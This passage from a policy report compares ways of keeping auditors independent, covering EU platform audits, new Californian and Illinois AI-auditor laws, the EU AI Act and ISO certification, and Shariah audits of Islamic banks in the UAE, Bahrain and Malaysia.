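Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, provides one example of audit-washing, or presenting an audit as proof of good conduct. It advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a civil liberties group's method. *Outsider Oversight* points out that this accuracy claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how the company had collected people's photographs.

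The DSA audits attracted similar worries while the law was still a draft. The Counter Extremism Project (2021), a non-profit, warned that long relationships with clients could discourage auditors from making negative findings. It wanted a strict separation between auditing and consulting.

Holznagel makes more specific criticisms of the finished audits. EY and KPMG gave no conclusion on several important duties because the Commission was already investigating the platforms. EY's agreement with Meta let Meta interpret ambiguous terms. Facebook offers a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but campaigners complain that the setting does not stay on, and EY did not raise the problem in its audit. In its audit of YouTube, EY wrote that it gave no "opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on how the algorithms were designed and operated.

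The auditors give reasons in their reports. EY said it could not be sure enough to give a conclusion because an investigation might turn up significant evidence to contradict it. This caution is understandable in a firm that has to stand by its opinion, but Holznagel replies that the law contains no such exemption. EY also said that algorithms may not always work as intended and may carry their programmers' biases, which is a better reason to test them than to leave them out.

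Before the first audits appeared, the European Commission expected their publication to bring a "step-change" in transparency and let the public compare platforms. It also describes audits as one source of information among several, so a positive conclusion does not stop it from investigating. The public has learned some new things. Facebook, for example, starts to treat a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and the first penalty is a 24-hour block, so critics can now debate whether that policy is too lenient.

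Holznagel shows convincingly that the audits were weak, but he does not show that the fee was the cause. X also chose and paid its auditor, FTI Consulting, yet FTI examined duties that were under investigation and reported seeing no evidence that X assessed risks in a "robust and effective way". X may have been easier to criticise, and one firm proves little, but FTI's work shows that under these rules an auditor can criticise the platform that pays it. Part of the weakness comes from the criteria. An assigned auditor on a fixed fee could reach the same lenient conclusion if it measured a platform against the platform's own benchmarks.

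The first audits may not be typical of later ones. X (2025) has published a second audit, covering August 2024 to June 2025, which lists each test with its timing and result.

### Comparing the remedies

Having a regulator assign auditors addresses the conflict of interest most directly, since an auditor has no reason to please a client who cannot rehire it. But the regulator needs enough qualified auditors to choose from and a list of everyone who must have an audit, which New York City does not have for hiring tools. The regulator must also be independent. Debadityo Sinha of Vidhi Legal, an Indian policy centre, told Mongabay India that the agency overseeing India's new auditors could become "pliant to industry or government pressures". This would be a serious problem where the government runs the AI system, as the Dutch government did with student grants.

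When fees are pooled, companies no longer pay their auditors directly, but a company that chooses its auditor can still shop around for a lenient one. A fund that pays auditors too little will also get the same empty reports. Gujarat's current system suggests that a central fund may not be essential, since factories there pay a fixed fee to an auditor they did not choose. California's law on AI auditors also has a rule about payment. Islamic banks face the same conflict of interest when they pay the scholars who judge their products.

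Rotating auditors looks like a weaker remedy. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at one factory, and auditors still invented readings. A new auditor has little reason to be stricter than the last if the factory chooses both. *Outsider Oversight* does cite a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. But in finance the evidence on compulsory rotation is mixed, because auditors lose knowledge of a client when they change clients. That loss would be large at an AI developer, where a new team might need months to learn how the company trains and monitors its models.

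Re-checks are probably the easiest remedy to add to existing AI audits, because a regulator could repeat a random sample of the audits without changing who hires the auditors. New York State's Comptroller did something similar with New York City's reviews of employers, and found many apparent faults that the city had missed. Re-checks deter bad work only if auditors expect them and stand to lose money or their licence. They work better on calculations and tests than on judgements about what is fair or safe.

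When the law gives outside researchers access, they choose their own targets and the company does not pay them. Outsiders uncovered the bias in the hospital algorithm that predicted cost. But outsiders depend on finding usable data, and companies can threaten them. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its ads, and Instagram threatened AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, with legal action.

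The DSA gives researchers a right to some platform data, and the yearly audit is supposed to check that platforms respect that right. The auditors of Facebook and TikTok did not check this because the Commission was investigating it.

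## Laws that license auditors or require audits

New York City requires employers to audit their hiring tools but does not vet the auditors. In California, two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 set rules for AI auditors but do not require any company to hire one. Two months earlier, Illinois had ordered yearly audits of the largest AI developers without specifying who is qualified to carry them out.

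### Designated experts in California

The first Californian law, SB 813, creates an official status for AI auditors, the independent verification organization (IVO). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the state has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing the metrics and methods to assess them. Companies, universities, non-profits and individuals can apply. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish its selection criteria and write the rules for applying for and losing the status by 1 January 2028.

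Applicants must describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency judges whether an applicant is competent, but the law does not require it to decide how much error or bias an AI system may have. Unless the agency's criteria prevent it, one IVO could judge a lending model by its impact ratio and another by its calibration.

An IVO may charge the company it examines a reasonable market rate, but it may not accept payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus for a clean report. The company can still choose its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system.

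When deciding whether to suspend an IVO or end its status, the agency's procedures must let it consider ignored standards where those standards were appropriate, misleading statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's competence or integrity. The theft of METR's access key shows why auditors' cybersecurity matters.

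Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature, starting a year after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's methods and describes any change in its funding or governance that could affect its independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The reports need not include audit findings, so a bank that reads one might not learn whether the model it wants to buy did well.

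Under SB 813, if an AI system harms somebody who then sues, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A hospital sued over a missed case of sepsis could cite a favourable audit of its alarm, and the patient's family could reply that the auditor had tested the wrong thing. This gives companies a modest reason to pay for an audit.

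### The commission that California dropped

Some summaries of SB 813 describe a state commission on AI safety, which appeared only in an earlier draft. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June version, explains that seven commissioners would have written two standards for AI systems, one for complying with state law and one for substantially exceeding it.

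The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough about health care, finance, education and every other field that uses AI. It also complained that the draft left unclear whether the standards would be advice or, in effect, regulation. The enacted law has no commission. Instead, the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the Legislature. This change addresses the objection about expertise but removes the body that would have had to say how safe an AI system should be.

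### The auditor registry

The second law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an organisation needs to comply with state law. A newspaper or university team that tests a product on its own initiative would probably not need to register, because it is not checking a company's controls on somebody else's behalf.

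Each auditor gets a registration number, which it must show in its advertising. The public will be able to look up the laws each auditor checks compliance with, its certifications, the standards it applies and its basis for claiming that its methods are accurate.

The rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed than New York's:

- An auditor must not have a financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable fee is allowed.
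- It must not audit a system or control that it designed, built or operated for the client.
- It must not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the client while it is under way.

The last rule was stronger in an earlier version of the bill, which barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the enacted law, an auditor can write a lenient report and apply for a job with the client days later.

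The auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it. The report must list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any serious gaps in the evidence or access. This rule would have helped readers of the EU's platform audits, who often could not tell how an auditor had tested a claim. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years, long enough for a regulator or court to recheck old work.

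Under AB 1405, an audit firm may not stop employees from telling the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the registry about suspected violations, or retaliate against those who do. Anyone else can report misconduct through the registry's website. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. The agency acts on reports of violations, and New York City's experience suggests that few people will complain if few see the audits.

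Licensed accountants can meet the rules on independence and report content by following their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The "big four" firms that audited most of the large platforms in Europe could therefore enter the Californian market fairly easily.

Small auditors may find registration harder to afford. The state estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Fees are capped at the scheme's reasonable cost, but they could approach it. If 50 auditors split $5 million a year equally, each would pay $100,000.

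### The objection that standards do not exist

The Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed AB 1405 as well. Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings, reports that the Chamber's representative called the bill "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards or professional framework for judging an auditor's quality. She warned that a registry without them would encourage inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". In an earlier letter, the Chamber and three technology trade groups had called the field "virtually non-existent".

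The bills' supporters replied that the state has to start somewhere. The chief executive of the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI legislation, told the same hearing that business could not work without audited accounts and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued that independent experts could develop standards and adapt them as the technology changes. Staff of the Assembly committee drew on the trade groups' letter to suggest that, if the lack of a framework is the main obstacle to requiring audits, the state should build one.

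Some of the bills' supporters also had money at stake. The audit firm BABL AI announced its support for AB 1405 on its website (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). The firm and its competitors would all have to register, and official recognition could bring BABL AI customers. Companies that would pay for audits have the opposite interest, and a software trade group warned the Legislature in 2025 that audits are costly.

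The Chamber was right about the state of the field. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to. But this is a better argument against relying heavily on audits than against registering auditors, because rules against auditing your own work are useful even when the tests are poor.

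The enacted text addresses only part of the Chamber's objection. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If no appropriate standards are available for a particular kind of system in 2029, a registered auditor can use its own method and still comply. Customers could then use the registry to avoid an auditor with an obvious conflict of interest, but not to judge the quality of an audit.

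Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction, though it would prefer the federal government to require assessments.

### Illinois orders audits

Illinois passed an audit requirement before a profession of AI auditors had formed. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, made it the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on large AI developers, and the first to require an independent audit of their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit rule applies to developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after most of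 the act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

Developers must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describe any material departures, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, and the public can read a high-level summary on the developer's website. Outsiders are much more likely to learn what an auditor found under this act than under SB 813 or AB 1405.

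The act has a weakness that also affected the EU's platform audits. Each developer writes its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and then has to follow it, so an auditor could correctly report that a company had fully followed a weak framework. The penalties are also small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Even for a developer just at the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue.

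The act directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no such standards exist yet for catastrophic AI risk. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, calls auditing of this kind "a profession that does not exist". Accountants know how to test whether a company follows its procedures, but few can judge whether a model might help someone build a weapon. Specialist organizations such as METR can investigate the model but are small, and METR's longest experience is with reviews that developers invited. An audit team will probably need both accountants and AI specialists.

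MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delayed start of the Illinois requirement gave the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise for these audits. California's IVOs would be natural candidates to conduct them, but California's deadline for settling its criteria is the day the Illinois requirement begins, so the state may designate IVOs too late for the first round.

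OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. It covers catastrophic risks and applies only to the developers of the most advanced models, so it will not help someone whose bank uses an unfair lending model.

### Virginia's study

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* names Virginia alongside California and Illinois. A Virginia bill would originally have offered IVOs a state licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Legislators changed it to require a study instead. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, what it would cost and what other states do. The Transparency Coalition, which lobbies for such laws, expects a licensing bill in early 2027.

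Virginia's act defines the purpose of these assessments as preventing "personal injury and property damage". That covers injuries caused by a faulty hospital alarm, but a student wrongly flagged for a fraud check or a borrower refused a loan because of race has suffered neither in the ordinary sense. A scheme built on this definition could therefore leave out discrimination altogether.

### The White House accord

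On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company first needs controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave. An internal team then checks the controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks whether they work. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

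The design is sensible, particularly the board committee, because managers can easily ignore criticism from an auditor that reports only to them. But the accord creates no legal duty, though it mentions that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

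In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai points out that the accord also does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. California's laws try to supply these rules. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but this interest does not weaken her point. Under the accord, one company could keep its promise by hiring a demanding evaluator with wide access, and another by paying the firm that designed its controls to check a few of them.

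### A federal proposal to do both

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that a Republican and a Democratic member of Congress released for discussion in June 2026, combined the Californian and Illinois approaches. It would let a federal centre license IVOs and would require large developers to retain one to check their compliance twice a year. Developers would have to give the IVO access to unredacted records and staff. The centre could discipline bad auditors and refer developers' violations to the Attorney General.

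Anthropic published its own proposal the same month. The company wants evaluators to see unredacted risk reports and publish their own reviews, and it suggests government money or a pooled fund so that no evaluator depends on one developer. The fund would resemble the one in the Gujarat experiment, except that developers would apparently still engage the evaluators themselves. Amodei went further in an essay and argued that authorities should be able to block a model's release, as they can ground an unsafe aircraft.

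| | Must anyone have an audit? | Does anyone approve the auditors? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Employers that use covered hiring tools, yearly | No |
| California | No | Yes, through IVO status by 2028 and compulsory registration from 2029 |
| Illinois | Large developers, yearly from 2028 | No |
| White House accord | Six companies have promised to | No |
| Federal draft bill | Large developers, twice a year | Yes, by federal licence |

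Congress has not passed the federal bill, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* described federal legislation as unlikely in the near term.

### How the EU checks high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes several uses of AI in lending and education as high-risk, including judging whether people are creditworthy, deciding who gets into a school or university, marking students' work and watching for cheating in exams. The companies that develop systems for these uses, called providers, must manage the risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

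For these uses, however, the provider itself checks that it has met the requirements. It reviews its quality management, compares its documentation with the act and signs a declaration that the system conforms. Regulators can investigate afterwards, but no outside auditor has to examine a credit-scoring model before a bank uses it. The reason given in the act's preamble is that outside certifiers have little experience with this kind of AI. The European Commission can later require outside assessment for these uses.

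The act also applies only to systems that count as AI. Its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the act would probably not have covered the Dutch student-grant profile, which used a fixed table of points.

EU law on medical devices generally requires software that informs diagnosis or treatment, including AI, to be approved by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The AI Act adds requirements to that assessment. The notified body gets full access to the data used to train and test the system, and must run tests itself if the manufacturer's are unsatisfactory. It can ask for access to the model and its parameters when everything else has proved insufficient.

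These powers are stronger than those any of the American laws gives an auditor. A notified body examining a sepsis alarm could find out how the developer had defined sepsis. But the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, so the conflict of interest remains, though the body could lose its designation if it fails in its duties.

The act's high-risk rules were due to apply to lending and education from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Delays in writing the technical standards were one of the main reasons for the postponement.

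### What an ISO certificate covers

Companies that want a certificate now can seek one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. The organisation must assess its AI's risks and possible effects on people, choose controls and justify any it leaves out, check its own work, and correct what goes wrong. An outside certifier then examines whether it does so.

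ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from 2025, applies to the certifiers. It sets out what their auditors need to know about AI and how they should plan and carry out audits. A national accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent. For this one type of audit, the two standards supply some of what the Chamber of Commerce said was missing.

They set no limit on unfairness or error. Suppose a lender's policy is to calculate impact ratios every quarter and have a committee review any below 0.80. One quarter, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.62. The committee records that the gap reflects differences in credit history and leaves the model alone. The lender could keep its certificate because it followed its procedure and kept good records, even though nobody looked for a fairer model the way Relman Colfax did at Upstart.

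The same can happen with safety. A hospital software company might test its sepsis alarm against billing records, as Epic did, and file the results properly. A certifier would find a completed validation. To discover that the alarm misses most cases, the certifier would have to question the definition of sepsis or test the alarm on other patients, and certifying a management system does not normally involve such a test.

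A certificate still has some value. A lender that calculates its ratios every quarter is more likely to notice a problem than one that never does, and a later auditor can use its records. An organisation with good routines may also catch faults that appear after an update, which a single test of the model would miss.

California's agency will have to decide how much weight to give such certificates. SB 813 requires it to consider existing standards and, where practicable, to accept audits done for similar purposes. Both Californian laws define a covered audit in terms of internal controls, processes and systems. If the agency relies on management standards, a registered auditor could spend most of its time on paperwork and never run the model.

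Some newer certificates include tests of the product. Desai describes a scheme from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, the organisation behind a standard for AI agents. It combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

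## Shariah audits of Islamic banks

Laws on AI audits often leave open what standard a system has to meet. In Islamic banking, religious scholars set the standard for each bank, and in some countries an outside auditor then tests whether the bank has followed their rulings. This Shariah audit covers the bank's contracts and daily operations. The industry is large; Islamic banks in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had assets of 1.4 trillion dirhams, about $380 billion, in June 2026, according to the central bank's (CBUAE) *The UAE Islamic Finance and Halal Industry Strategy*.

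### How an Islamic bank finances a house

Islamic law prohibits riba, gharar and maysir. Riba is interest, an agreed increase on a loan. Gharar is excessive uncertainty, as in a contract that lets the seller of a house fix the price after the buyer has signed. Maysir is gambling, as when two people who own no property stake money on whether house prices will rise.

Suppose a customer wants a house that costs 1,000,000 dirhams. A conventional bank would lend the money at interest. An Islamic bank can instead buy the house and resell it to the customer for 1,500,000, payable in 240 monthly instalments of 6,250. This sale at a disclosed mark-up is called a murabaha. The customer pays about as much as on a 20-year mortgage at 4.4 per cent, so critics call this interest under another name. Defenders answer that the bank is trading in a real house. The bank has to own the house before selling it,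 bears the loss if it burns down during that time, and cannot add to its profit if the customer pays late.

In the UAE, the bank's managers design such a product and draft the contract. Several other groups then deal with it, as CBUAE's *Shari’ah Governance Framework* explains.

| Who | Task | What this means for the house |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of scholars | Interprets the rules and approves the contract | Rules that the bank must own the house before it sells it |
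| Internal Shariah control | Reviews transactions before and after the bank carries them out | Checks that the documents are in the right order |
| Internal Shariah audit | Examines the year's business independently of the other departments | Tests completed sales and reports mistakes to the board and the scholars |
| External Shariah auditor, if the bank has one | Gives an opinion on the bank's compliance | Tests sales again and judges whether the internal checks work |

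The external auditor might take a sample of files and compare the dates on which the bank bought and sold each house. If a customer signed on 3 March and the bank bought the house on 5 March, the bank sold something it did not yet own. A financial auditor could easily see nothing wrong, because the customer is paying the right instalments and the bank is recording them correctly. Under Islamic law, however, the sale may be void. According to *An analysis of shariah non-compliant events in Islamic banks*, a bank cannot count income from a void contract as profit, so it could lose the whole mark-up of 500,000 dirhams because it bought the house two days late.

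The auditor's chance of catching such a mistake depends on the size of the sample. If 2 per cent of a large bank's sales are in the wrong order, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* files is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

That is 64 per cent for 50 files and 95 per cent for 150. In the UAE, *Article (5) Purpose of the External Shari’ah Audit* (CBUAE, 2024) requires "reasonable and independent assurance", so the auditor does not have to check every sale.

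### What the auditor may not question

CBUAE's *Standard re External Shari’ah Audit for Islamic Financial Institutions* ranks the rules that an auditor applies. The country's commercial law and its implementing rules come first, followed by the rulings of the Higher Shari'ah Authority, a group of five to seven scholars attached to the central bank. The rulings of the audited bank's own committee come last, and only count if they do not contradict the Authority's. The committee must rule on any question the auditor meets that none of these answers.

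The auditor does not assess the committee's competence or evaluate its rulings, and if the two disagree about religious law, the committee's view prevails. In the house example, the auditor can report that the bank sold a house too early, but cannot report that a murabaha is disguised interest. The committee's rulings give the auditor a definite criterion, which most AI auditors lack. A clean audit therefore shows customers that the bank followed its scholars' rulings, but does not show whether those rulings were right.

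If an auditor notices that a committee's ruling conflicts with one from the Higher Shari'ah Authority, the auditor sends a special report to the committee, which decides whether to accept the criticism. Auditors must also promptly tell the central bank about violations of its rules and any other significant findings. Without this requirement, letting the committee judge criticism of its own work would be a serious weakness.

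### The UAE's rules for external auditors

The UAE's standard is unusually specific about who may carry out a Shariah audit. An audit firm needs the central bank's approval, a written method and normally three years' experience in the field. At least two-thirds of the team must be Shariah audit specialists, each with a degree in Islamic law or a related subject, a professional certificate, seven years' experience, and good Arabic and English. The team as a whole also needs accounting and legal experience.

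The bank's shareholders appoint the firm each year and set its fee, on a recommendation that the board or its audit committee makes in coordination with the scholars. The bank therefore still chooses and pays its auditor, the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. But several rules make it harder for the bank to punish bad news:

- The bank needs the central bank's approval to dismiss the auditor, and a difference of opinion is not a valid reason.
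- The auditor owes the bank no confidentiality when it gives the central bank information for supervision, and must hand over the documents behind its conclusions on request.
- The firm may not sell the bank other services that would endanger its independence.
- The bank must change firms at least every six years, and the partner in charge every three.

The auditor may examine anything it needs to form an opinion, including contracts, branches, the division of profits between shareholders and investors, and the bank's IT systems. It can also rely on the internal auditors' work after checking their competence, performance, scope and place in the organisation.

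The public sees only part of the audit's findings. The central bank must approve the auditor's report before it goes to shareholders, and the bank then publishes it with its annual accounts. The published version must include any reservations, but not confidential details of the transactions. The auditor describes weaknesses in the bank's internal controls in a separate report, which only the audit committee and the scholars receive.

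There has been little time to see how these rules work. The central bank's rulebook lists their effective date as 29 November 2024, but under the standard's last article, it takes effect one financial year after it is issued.

### Where external audits are compulsory

An Islamic bank in the UAE does not need an external Shariah audit unless the central bank or the Higher Shari'ah Authority asks for one. The standard recommends an audit at least every three years but does not require it. Under a 2025 law, the Authority can order an audit of any Islamic bank at the bank's expense.

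The UAE's central bank also examines banks itself, so they are supervised even without compulsory external audits. In June 2025, after its examinations found breaches, it barred one bank's Islamic window (the section of a conventional bank that offers Islamic products) from taking new customers for six months and fined the bank about 3.5 million dirhams (CBUAE, 2025).

Malaysia's rules are similar. In its 2019 policy *Shariah Governance*, the central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, expects banks to show that their arrangements for complying with Islamic law work in practice. Banks must carry out internal Shariah audits, but external ones are voluntary. In their review *Towards Strengthening Shariah Governance*, Mohd Zamri, Asni and Rosman note that the central bank can order an independent audit when it thinks one is necessary, and they argue for making external audits a regular part of the system.

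Bahrain requires external Shariah audits every year. Under the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Shari'a Governance* (2017), the bank's managers first report on their controls and state that the controls work. An external auditor approved by the central bank then tests samples of transactions and gives an opinion on the managers' report. The model opinion in the central bank's *Appendix SG 1* leaves the choice of procedures to the auditor. The auditor may be the firm that already audits the bank's accounts, which saves money but makes the bank a more valuable client to that firm.

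### The international standard-setters

Two organisations write international standards for Islamic finance. AAOIFI, the Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions, issues religious and accounting standards, and Bahrain and the UAE require banks to follow its Shariah standards. The Islamic Financial Services Board (IFSB) writes standards mainly for regulators. In 2022 the two consulted on a joint framework for Shariah governance and received more than 800 comments, according to AAOIFI's *Post-Public Consultation Update and Clarifications on the Exposure Draft*. They have since published separate documents.

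In December 2024, AAOIFI (2024) approved a revised governance standard, GS 1, along with companion standards on how banks should appoint scholars and how the scholars should work and report. A year later, AAOIFI (2025) waived the external Shariah audit that GS 1 calls for if an institution's financial auditor follows AAOIFI's own auditing standards. Under a standard that AAOIFI (2025) issued the same day, that auditor gives an opinion on Shariah compliance as well as on the accounts.

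AAOIFI's reason for the exemption was that two audits duplicated work and cost too much. The exemption is less of a retreat than it sounds, because it keeps the independent opinion and removes only the second engagement. Its success will depend on who does the audit. An accounting firm can easily check the dates on a house sale, but may not recognise an unusual contract that breaks a ruling. To make the combined audit as good as a separate one, AAOIFI's members will need something like the UAE's rule that specialists make up two-thirds of the team.

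In July 2025 the IFSB published its advice to regulators, *Guiding Principles for Effective Supervision of Sharīʻah Governance*, and recommended that they adopt it by January 2027. The principles do not require external audits. If a bank has one, the regulator should check that the auditor is independent and qualified, and the auditor should report important findings directly to the regulator. A firm that advises a bank on Islamic law should not also audit it.

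The IFSB also wants banks to record how they obtained each ruling and disclose the reasoning behind it, so that they cannot quietly shop around for a favourable scholar. It says banks should report every breach to the regulator, however small, and publicly disclose procedural lapses that cost nobody money as well as breaches with a financial effect.

### What disclosed breaches reveal

When an Islamic bank earns money in breach of Shariah, it is supposed to give the money away. In Bahrain the money must go to a reputable charity with no connection to the bank's scholars or senior staff, normally within 12 months and always within 24. The scholars and auditors must also investigate the cause to prevent a repeat. A bank therefore loses money when an auditor finds a breach, whereas a New York employer can publish a poor impact ratio and keep using the same hiring tool.

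All 16 of Malaysia's Islamic banks disclosed breaches in their annual reports between 2015 and 2020, although the disclosures did not fully meet the central bank's requirements. Mohamed and Ibrahim (2024) built a disclosure index from these reports in *The Shariah non-compliance (SNC) disclosure index of Islamic banks in Malaysia*. In *The Practice of Reporting Shariah Non-Compliant Income in the Annual Financial Report*, Mat Nor and Md Sawari examined whether banks follow the central bank's policy on financial and compliance reporting, in place since 2018. They suspected that a few of the reports by banks' scholars did not adequately cover unlawful income.

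Counts of reported breaches are hard to interpret. Suppose one bank commits 50 breaches and its auditors find 40 per cent of them, while another commits 100 and its auditors find 10 per cent. The better-run bank reports 20 breaches and the worse one only 10. A rise in reported breaches after a country introduced external audits could mean that the audits were working. Research on disclosure can show whether banks are open about the mistakes they find, but not how many they miss.

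In a fairer test, independent teams would re-check a random sample of contracts at banks with and without external auditors, as the researchers in Gujarat re-measured pollution. Mohd Zamri, Asni and Rosman acknowledge that the effect of external Shariah audits on banks and public confidence still needs empirical study.

*Qur’anic Foundations for the Institutionalisation of External Shariah Audit* (Mohd Zamri, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study of internal Shariah audits in Bahrain by Khalid, Haron and Masron. The study found that the audits' effectiveness was significantly related to the auditors' competence and the quality of their work, but not to their independence. Independence may still matter, because the study could have missed a real effect, especially if most of the auditors were about equally independent and there was little variation to compare. The result suggests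 that a bank gains little from an independent auditor who doesn't understand the contracts.

### Scholars on the bank's payroll

The scholars also face a conflict of interest, because the bank pays them to decide whether it may sell a profitable product. *Impact of the Higher Shariah Authority (HSA) on Shariah Governance* (Kamal, Hasan and Mohd Noor, 2026) asked 15 specialists in the UAE about this. Eight worked at four Islamic banks, six at five Islamic windows, and one at an advisory firm.

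Some of the 15 interviewees described heavy pressure before the Higher Shari'ah Authority began work in 2018 and the central bank issued detailed governance rules in 2020. One said managers had got Shariah staff dismissed for standing in the way of business. Banks now need the Authority's approval to remove a scholar or the head of a Shariah department. When one bank tried to replace a scholar, the Authority investigated and refused. All 15 thought the Authority's overall effect was positive.

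The specialists interviewed had good reason to like the Authority, which has protected their jobs and increased demand and pay for people with their skills. Kamal and colleagues did not interview customers or the managers who had supposedly applied the pressure. But the specialists' accounts of dismissals and of the blocked removal describe particular events, so they deserve more weight than the specialists' general approval of the Authority.

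The Authority's funding also avoids part of the problem. Islamic financial institutions share its costs, and the central bank appoints its members for three-year terms, so no member depends on a single bank. Bahrain relies more on disclosure and requires each bank to publish the total it pays its scholars. That figure would help a reader spot unusually generous pay, but it does not show what any one scholar earns.

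Many scholars serve several banks at once. A scholar with five posts depends less on any one bank, which may make it easier to say no, and he will have seen more kinds of contract than a colleague at a single bank. But he has less time for each bank and may hesitate to condemn at one what he has approved at another. The interviews in the UAE point to a different problem, which is that banks that shared scholars sometimes got contradictory rulings on products before the reforms.

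Bahrain instructs banks to consider whether a scholar has enough time, and forbids scholars to use one bank's secrets to help another. The IFSB wants regulators to collect details of scholars' outside posts and pay. A strict limit on how many posts each scholar can hold would free up scholars' time, but it would also require a larger number of qualified scholars.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. An auditor needs to understand both Islamic commercial law and accounting, and Mohd Zamri, Asni and Rosman name the shortage of such people and the lack of clear standards among the main obstacles to external audits in Malaysia. In the UAE, banks have sometimes spent months finding a head for a Shariah department, only for the Authority to reject the candidate. Some of the specialists suggested that the Authority publish its criteria and check appointments after banks make them.

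### When scholars disagree

Schools of Islamic law differ on some common contracts. In a sale and buy-back, known as *bay' al-inah*, a bank sells a customer an asset for 12,000, payable in a year, and immediately buys it back for 10,000 in cash. The customer leaves with 10,000 and a debt of 12,000. Malaysia's central scholars have permitted this under certain conditions, drawing on the Shafi'i school, which gives more weight to the outward form of each sale. Most scholars in the Gulf reject it as a loan at interest. Competent auditors in Kuala Lumpur and Manama could therefore reach opposite conclusions about identical contracts, and each could be correct under the rules applied locally.

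A central authority can settle such disputes within one country. In the UAE, the Authority's rulings bind every Islamic bank, so auditors have one standard to apply and banks have less opportunity to shop for a lenient opinion. Some of the specialists Kamal and colleagues interviewed complained that this arrangement leaves too little room for *ijtihad*, a scholar's independent reasoning, and that the Authority interferes in commercial details such as how a bank calculates profit. Other scholars have argued that regulators need not impose one set of standards as long as banks can adopt them voluntarily. The critics have a point about flexibility, but a customer can hardly compare two banks' audits if each bank's scholars apply different rules.

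### How kosher certifiers earned trust

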